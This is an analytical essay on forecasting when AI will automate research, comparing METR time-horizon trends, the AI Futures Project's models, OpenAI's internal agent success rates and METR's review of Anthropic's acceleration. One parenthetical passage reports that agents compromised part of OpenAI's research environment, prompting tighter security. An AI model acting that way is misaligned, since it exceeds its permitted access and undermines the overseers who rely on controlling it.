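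The three ways of setting the date gave similar answers, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is only weak support, because the forecasters chose the settings for all three themselves and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing its settings.

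The current version, from November 2026, hardly uses a required horizon. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

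The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The simulated dates moved later when the forecasters also required that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that this could happen but puts the chance somewhat under 50%.

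This version avoids the argument about whether the required horizon is one month or 100 years, but its measure of pace still leaves out these constraints. METR measured the pace with scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. If progress on messy work has sped up less than progress on tests, the forecast is too early, and no setting in the model would reveal the error.

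Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a similar objection to Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli argues that METR's report covers only AI research. People who expect a longer wait usually think that the step from AI research to other expert work depends on things like collecting data in those fields, and an acceleration at Anthropic is no evidence against that. In the terms of the 2025 forecast, this bottleneck would be another gap, between automating AI research and automating other expert work. Tadepalli finds it plausible but hasn't studied it closely enough to take a firm position.

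### Work left for people

Economic models instead estimate how much of the work people still have to do. The AI Futures Project describes two of them, the Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both divide AI research and development into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. GATE's median settings give human-level AI in 2034. Both models treat a task as either automated or not, so they have no separate category for tasks that AI does but a person has to check.

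Kwa built a smaller model of the same kind, with 8 settings where the AI Futures Model has 33, and without time horizons. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks and does them very fast, the remaining human work limits the speed-up of research labour to

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

The share of work that is automated approaches but never reaches 100%. Kwa put it at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, when the speed-up would be 100 times.

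Checking is missing here too, because people in the model work only on tasks that AI can't do. It isn't hard to add. Suppose that checking an automated task takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would have needed to do it. The speed-up becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-f+cf}$$

At 50% automation, a *c* of one fifth lowers the speed-up from 2 to 1.67, which few people would notice in practice. At 99% automation, it lowers the speed-up from 100 to 4.8, and even a *c* of one twentieth lowers it to about 17. Checking time therefore becomes the main limit when AI does nearly all the work, and a forecaster who fits a model to today's speed-ups could miss it completely.

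The effect on Kwa's dates would be smaller than it looks from these numbers, because research depends on both labour and computing power. If progress rises with the fifth root of labour, which is within Kwa's range, a 100-fold speed-up of labour makes progress 2.5 times as fast, and a 4.8-fold speed-up makes it 1.4 times as fast. The effect would not be reduced in this way for office work that needs little computing power.

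### Lags and definitions

The milestones in the AI 2027 forecasts happen inside an AI company, whose staff can use a new model before the public hears of it. For other employers, a forecaster may want to add a lag between when AI can do the work and when those employers let it do so.

Readers can't always tell whether a published date allows for slowdowns such as government intervention. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project hadn't settled this for its own forecasts. Its supplementary notes implied that they did allow for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed they didn't. The dates are now for AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone planning around them has to add political and organisational delays separately.

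Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), think those delays matter most. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast it has effects. On this view, a forecaster who estimates the capability date to the month and then adds "a year or two for adoption" has put the most effort into the less important estimate. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which a fixed lag can't represent.

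Forecasters can easily add a lag between capability and adoption, but it is hard to check. The lag combines the time needed to retrain staff and rewrite contracts with the time spent waiting for agents to make fewer mistakes, and only the second part gets shorter as agents improve. It also applies the same delay to every job, although an employer may let agents make internal charts years before letting them work on payment software.

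Forecasters can avoid estimating a lag by building the constraint into the definition of the event they forecast. For example, in its 2026 forecasts, the AI Futures Project counts the automated coder as having arrived when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with that preference has already taken into account failed runs, misread instructions and the hours spent checking the AI's work.

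The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel, polled in April and May, forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047. Requiring AI to pass the bar in every occupation explains some of the difference between these dates and the AI Futures Project's. If AI passed it in 99 of 100 occupations by 2032 and in the last one in 2050, the correct forecast would be 2050.

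Definitions can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task without help, and 2116 for full automation of all occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, 69 years is a surprisingly long gap. Some respondents may have allowed for delays from laws, customers and slow employers. The AI Futures Project thinks most experts haven't thought much about such forecasts, and notes that their answers also changed a lot with the form of the question.

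Even with a good definition, a forecaster predicting when a company would prefer AI to its engineers needs a quantity to extrapolate and a level at which the preference changes. This is why Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed at the required horizons.

### Paying twice for the same failing

Each correction is reasonable individually, but several of them may count the same weakness more than once. For example, an agent that often misreads vague instructions fails more tasks, so requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast. The agent also does worse on real work than on METR's tidy tasks, so a forecaster requires a longer horizon. It needs clear descriptions and tests, so the forecaster adds a gap for feedback loops. Managers who have seen it misread an instruction wait before they use it, which lengthens the adoption lag.

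Suppose a forecaster starts from Lifland's first method, assumes exponential growth with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and applies every correction in full. Extending the time horizon from six months to ten years adds 19 months. The named gaps, excluding those for time horizon and for cost and speed, add 18 months. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% adds 24 months on METR's usual curve, and an adoption lag might add another 24. The total is 85 months, or about seven years.

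The 19 months and the 18 months both account for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, so they overlap almost entirely. The 24 months added for the success rate overlap with them too. A 10-year horizon at a 99% success rate is equivalent to one of more than 400 years at 80%, and hardly anyone who picked ten years to be safe would have meant that. If half of the 24-month adoption lag comes from managers waiting for fewer mistakes, then 12 of those months are already included in the months added for the success rate.

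How much double counting matters depends on the growth assumption. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, raising the requirement from 10 years to 400 adds three or four months to the forecast, compared with 24 months if the doubling time stays constant. Double counting can therefore make little difference to a forecaster who expects superexponential growth, but one who expects exponential growth and is already inclined to be cautious can end up with a date that is years too late.

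Forecasters can find overlap between corrections by imagining that one failing has disappeared and asking which corrections would shrink. If agents stopped misreading vague instructions, for example, the feedback gap should get smaller. If the forecaster would also accept a shorter horizon and a shorter lag, the model counted the misreading three times.

Each of Lifland and Jurkovic's milestones adds only what the previous one left out. They set the first required horizon at about a month, expecting work on the later gaps to raise it to six months. They kept the gap for parallel projects small because an AI that can handle huge codebases would already have most of the skills it needs. Lifland also cut the feedback gap by 50% to 90% to account for problems that closing the earlier gaps would have solved.

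Lifland's forecast may still count some unknowns twice. Lifland's list includes 5.5 months for anything it has missed, and Lifland then moved the overall forecast from December 2028 to 2030, largely because of unknown unknowns. The two adjustments aren't quite the same, because the first covers missing abilities and the second also covers mistakes in the model. In December 2025, Lifland was glad to have made the second adjustment, since 2030 looked closer to the truth than 2028. By November 2026, Lifland's median for an AI that can fully replace human researchers was 2027.

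## Forecasts compared with what was measured afterwards

Lifland's changes of mind show how one forecaster reacted to new evidence, not whether forecasts tend to be right. Testing that requires comparing predictions made for a fixed date with the results, which is fairly easy for benchmark scores. Since September 2026 a rougher comparison has also been possible for real work, because OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents complete the tasks of the companies' own researchers.

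### Predictions of benchmark scores

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared the 421 responses with the results. The group leaned towards expecting fast progress, since half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

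| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the median forecasts were almost exactly right. The Cybench median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI at first counted the OSWorld median as fairly close, based on a result of 66.3%. It later corrected that result to 72.6%, which makes the median 13 points too low. The SWE-bench Verified median was 7 points too high.

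Percentage points understate some of these errors, because points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. In log-odds, Cybench scores rose about twice as much as the median forecaster expected. If the log-odds rose steadily through the year, the best score passed 62% in early July, about six months earlier than forecast. OSWorld scores reached the forecast level about three months early. At their 2025 pace, SWE-bench Verified scores would have needed another year to reach 88%, and they might not have reached it at all, since the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems.

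A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Some had not extrapolated the Cybench trend and only remarked that the test looked hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny. This second mistake had little to do with what the models could do.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. Accuracy on those scores is therefore little evidence of who is right about when such machines will arrive. Two forecasters can agree on every score and still expect very different progress over the next decade if one of them thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to useful work.

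Forecasters made a much larger error on money. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was around $6.4 billion. The forecast amounted to 3.4-fold growth, and 3.4 times the right starting figure would have been about $22 billion. That accounts for some 40% of the miss. Customers simply bought far more AI than a group of AI enthusiasts had predicted, although they had to put up with the failures and do the checking. (The same group expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.)

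Cotra came third in that survey, but her forecast for the following year soon looked too low. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. Reaching 24 hours from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours takes 2.3 doublings. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which was already 1.3 doublings higher. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

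The 12-hour estimate is so noisy that it would be weak evidence alone, and Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. These results made the January forecast look too cautious, but Opus 4.6 solved only four of the tasks reliably.

Reaching 100 hours by the end of December would have required the time horizon to double every 3.3 months. METR's fit for models since 2023 now puts the doubling time at 129 days (about 4.2 months), with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that pace the horizon would be about 60 hours. The suite Cotra was forecasting stops giving usable readings at 16 hours, so it can't be used to tell which estimate was closer.

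Cotra also suggests that horizons may soon stop mattering. Few year-long projects are single tasks in the way an hour-long bug fix is, because managers break big projects into pieces that different people can do. If that worked perfectly for agents, one that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and even a forecast of 100 hours would understate what agents can do. Cotra thinks it probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. The argument also depends on agents being consistent. A six-month project contains about twelve 80-hour pieces, and an agent that completes each piece 80% of the time would complete all twelve only 7% of the time unless somebody caught and repaired the failures.

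### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published its first report on its own researchers' use of agents. It used an AI classifier on the records of their coding agents to estimate how long each task would take a human and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI found that success rates had generally risen between January and July at several task lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

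The November report extended the series and changed the method. From March to October, OpenAI estimates, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. (Because the method changed, it would be wrong to halve the 35% on account of the interventions in the September data.)

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. This table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover broad groups of tasks and others cover a single kind.

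| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models | 25% |

Some outside evidence supports the high figure on technical questions. In September, OpenAI reported that posts to one of its main internal help channels had declined and that one team had stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. People seem to be asking agents those questions instead.

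Researchers value the agents more than a 46% success rate might suggest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have OpenAI's newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. In another survey, of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth at least as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. Both surveys asked hypothetical questions, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. But the survey answers make sense if most of the agents' failures do little harm and are easy to see. Researchers also complained of careless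 output that they had to review closely before building on it.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in its September report it said it had met the goal. By "research intern" OpenAI means an AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A month later, agents were completing 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. OpenAI could still have met its goal, because the definition includes human direction and sets no minimum success rate. But a forecaster who took "research intern" to mean an agent that could work unsupervised for a day would have been badly wrong.

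Google published a similar chart, covering only one period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

### Naam's comparison with projected horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam used these charts to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly mislead people about real work. Naam read from them that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reports because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for tool faults.

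He then took the 80% horizons that forecasters would project from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that horizons double with every five index points. These were 33 times as long as the actual horizon for OpenAI's model and 41 times as long for Google's, or roughly nine hours and six hours. The horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario, in which agents would by now be completing tasks that take months, was too long by a factor of more than 100.

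Naam accepts that the charts may be right about benchmarks and that exponential growth quickly makes up for a constant gap. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of 33 equals 22 months of progress and a factor of 100 equals 29 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. If that continued, forecasts based on benchmarks would overstate both the level of real capability and how fast it grows.

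### How fast success on real tasks has grown

OpenAI's own figures allow a test of this, using METR's logistic curve. On that curve, the log-odds of success fall by β each time a task doubles in length. If the horizon doubles and the slope stays the same, the log-odds at every fixed length rise by β. So if they rise by Δ in *m* months, then

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{m \times \beta}{\Delta}$$

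In the seven months from March to October, the rise from 23% to 46% added 1.05 to the log-odds, and the rise from 13% to 35% added 1.28. The calculation also needs β, the change in log-odds per doubling of task length, which has three reasonable values. METR's usual curve has a β of about 0.60. OpenAI's two groups of tasks are one doubling apart in length, so the difference between their log-odds gives a value for each month, 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October.

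| Slope used | Doubling time from 2–4 hour tasks | From 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (OpenAI, March) | 4.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 0.60 (METR's usual curve) | 4.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 0.46 (OpenAI, October) | 3.1 months | 2.5 months |

METR's current benchmark trend is a doubling every 129 days, or 4.2 months. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the capabilities index since late 2024, and iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, those rates give doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. On tasks of two to eight hours, success on real work seems to have improved about as fast as benchmark results, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Naam's argument.

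The calculation assumes one slope, but the two slopes from OpenAI's data are quite different. The success curve became flatter between March and October, which means that agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. When the curve flattens, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at different speeds, so there is no single doubling time.

### The difference between 50% and 80% success

A line through OpenAI's two points for each month, extended to where it crosses 50% and 80%, shows the size of the difference. The points sit at the geometric means of the groups' ranges, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes. The first row of the table gives METR's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview for comparison.

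| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h |
| OpenAI researchers' tasks, March 2026 | 51 min | 13 min |
| OpenAI researchers' tasks, October 2026 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| Growth in seven months | 2.6-fold | 1.3-fold |

On METR's trend, a horizon would grow by a factor of 3.1 in seven months. The 50% horizon on real tasks grew almost that fast, with a doubling time of five months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. So Naam seems to be right about 80% success, and the log-odds calculation about success rates nearer 50%.

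The 80% figures are very uncertain, because they are for tasks less than a tenth as long as the ones they were calculated from. If rounding put each of OpenAI's percentages off by up to half a point, the March figure could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure anywhere from 12 to 21. Even the fastest growth these ranges allow, from 9 minutes to 21, gives a doubling time of about six months. Naam used OpenAI's full chart, which includes shorter tasks, and also found slow growth.

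(OpenAI tightened security in its research environment in July, after agents had compromised part of it, and from August researchers could use its Astra model only under extra restrictions. That may have held back success rates in some of the months that Naam compares.)

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. In October, agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks was about a seventh of what METR had measured for Mythos Preview months earlier, and their 80% horizon was about a fifteenth. The factor of 33 is larger still because Naam compares real work with a projection for newer models, which is reasonable when the aim is to test projections. The projected nine hours are longer than any 80% horizon METR has measured. The 33-fold gap therefore combines a roughly 15-fold gap between real work and a measured benchmark result with a further factor of about two, which depends on the rule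 of thumb that converts index points into hours.

Ambiguous requests could explain part of the shortfall at 80%. Suppose one request in ten is too unclear for any agent to satisfy. An agent would then have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, this would cut the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. If one request in five were that unclear, no agent would have an 80% horizon.

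A constant share of impossible requests can't account for slow growth, though, because it shortens the horizon by the same factor every month. It can make the curve look flatter as success rates approach the ceiling, but to explain all the flattening between March and October, almost 40% of the longer requests would have to be impossible, which seems too many. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such requests anyway, and he still gets 16 minutes.

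More of the flattening probably comes from combining different kinds of work. Agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If some kinds of work stay hard at every task length, agents will not reach an 80% success rate overall, even as they get much better at the rest.

### Whose hours, which tasks and who grades

Naam concludes that the difference in speed between insiders and outsiders is too small to explain the gap in level. METR's task lengths are based on how long skilled outsiders take. Naam thinks insiders may work up to ten times as fast, but that would still leave more than a threefold gap at OpenAI.

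METR's comparison, on fixes to its own software, gave a factor of 5 to 18. OpenAI's September report defines task length only as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier estimated the time one of OpenAI's researchers would take, the October horizons must be multiplied by 5 to 18 to be comparable with METR's chart. The 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes becomes 11 to 40 hours, which includes the 16 hours that METR measured. The 80% horizon of 16 minutes becomes 80 minutes to nearly five hours, compared with four hours measured and about nine projected.

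A difference in whose hours are counted could therefore explain the whole gap at 50% success and much of it at 80%. Adjusting for Naam's tenfold figure reduces the gap at 80% to a factor of 3.3, or about seven months of progress instead of 22. This explanation supports METR's measurements more than it supports the forecasts. An employer wants to know how much of its own staff's time an agent can save, and its staff are insiders, so 16 minutes is closer to the right number than five hours.

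Infobae reports that OpenAI warned of another problem with the growth rates, which is that some of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. There are signs of this, since between January and August researchers particularly increased their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. The expected success rate is 54 percentage points higher for monitoring than for writing serving code. Even so, 43% of all requests would have had to move from the bottom of the table to the top to produce the whole rise from 23% to 46%, which seems unlikely within a single range of task lengths.

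Researchers may also have learned which requests agents handle well within each kind of work, which would raise the measured success rate. OpenAI says that researchers have begun to delegate higher-level work as agents improve, which would lower it. The net effect could be a rise or a fall.

Automatic grading tends to overstate agents' success, as METR's reviews of agents' code and the Center for AI Safety's trial of an AI judge both showed. The effect on the trend depends on whether the share of failures wrongly passed changes over time. If OpenAI's classifier had always passed 10% of failures, the true success rates on four-to-eight-hour tasks would be 3% in March and 28% in October, and real progress would have been faster than reported. If it had passed no failures in March but 13% of them in October, because the newer agents' failures look more convincing, the true rates would be 13%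 and 25%. The doubling time on METR's usual slope would then be 5.2 months instead of 3.3.

In September, OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If those made up a fifth of all sessions, a reported 46% could mean a true figure anywhere from 37% to 57%. I expect unclear outcomes to be more common on the messiest work, where agents do worst, so leaving them out probably makes the agents look slightly better than they are.

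None of these problems seems large enough to account for the whole rise at two to eight hours, but they could easily change a doubling time of four months to six, or to three.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR has studied the speed of progress at another company, Anthropic, with much better access but less published evidence. Over the eleven weeks to 29 October 2026, it examined internal data, including scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to its report as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

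The best public evidence of a speed-up is METR's estimate that the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose 1.9-fold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up and thinks that AI's help with research caused most of it.

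Most forecasters had expected less. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. The AI Futures Project had also given low odds to a result like this. Zvi was not surprised, and argues that anyone who was should conclude their earlier estimates were mistaken.

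But this acceleration is in a benchmark index. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. It also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. Its rate of 16.4 index points a year is only 17% higher than Epoch AI's 14, although the two figures cover overlapping periods, so comparing them doesn't cleanly separate earlier growth from later growth.

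Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where users of the newest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. The two figures conflict less than they seem to. If progress rises with the fifth root of labour, which is within the range Kwa used in his own model, 12 times as much labour would make progress only 1.6 times as fast.

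The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company can apparently double its pace on benchmarks before any agent can be trusted with the central work. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration that same autumn, which may mean that it is behind, or only that it set a higher bar for "significant".

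Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of this. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the cuts by saying the details would help other companies go faster. As Naam complains, Anthropic also hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how agents do on its researchers' tasks. OpenAI's percentages allow a calculation that outsiders can't yet repeat for Anthropic, the company with the largest measured acceleration.
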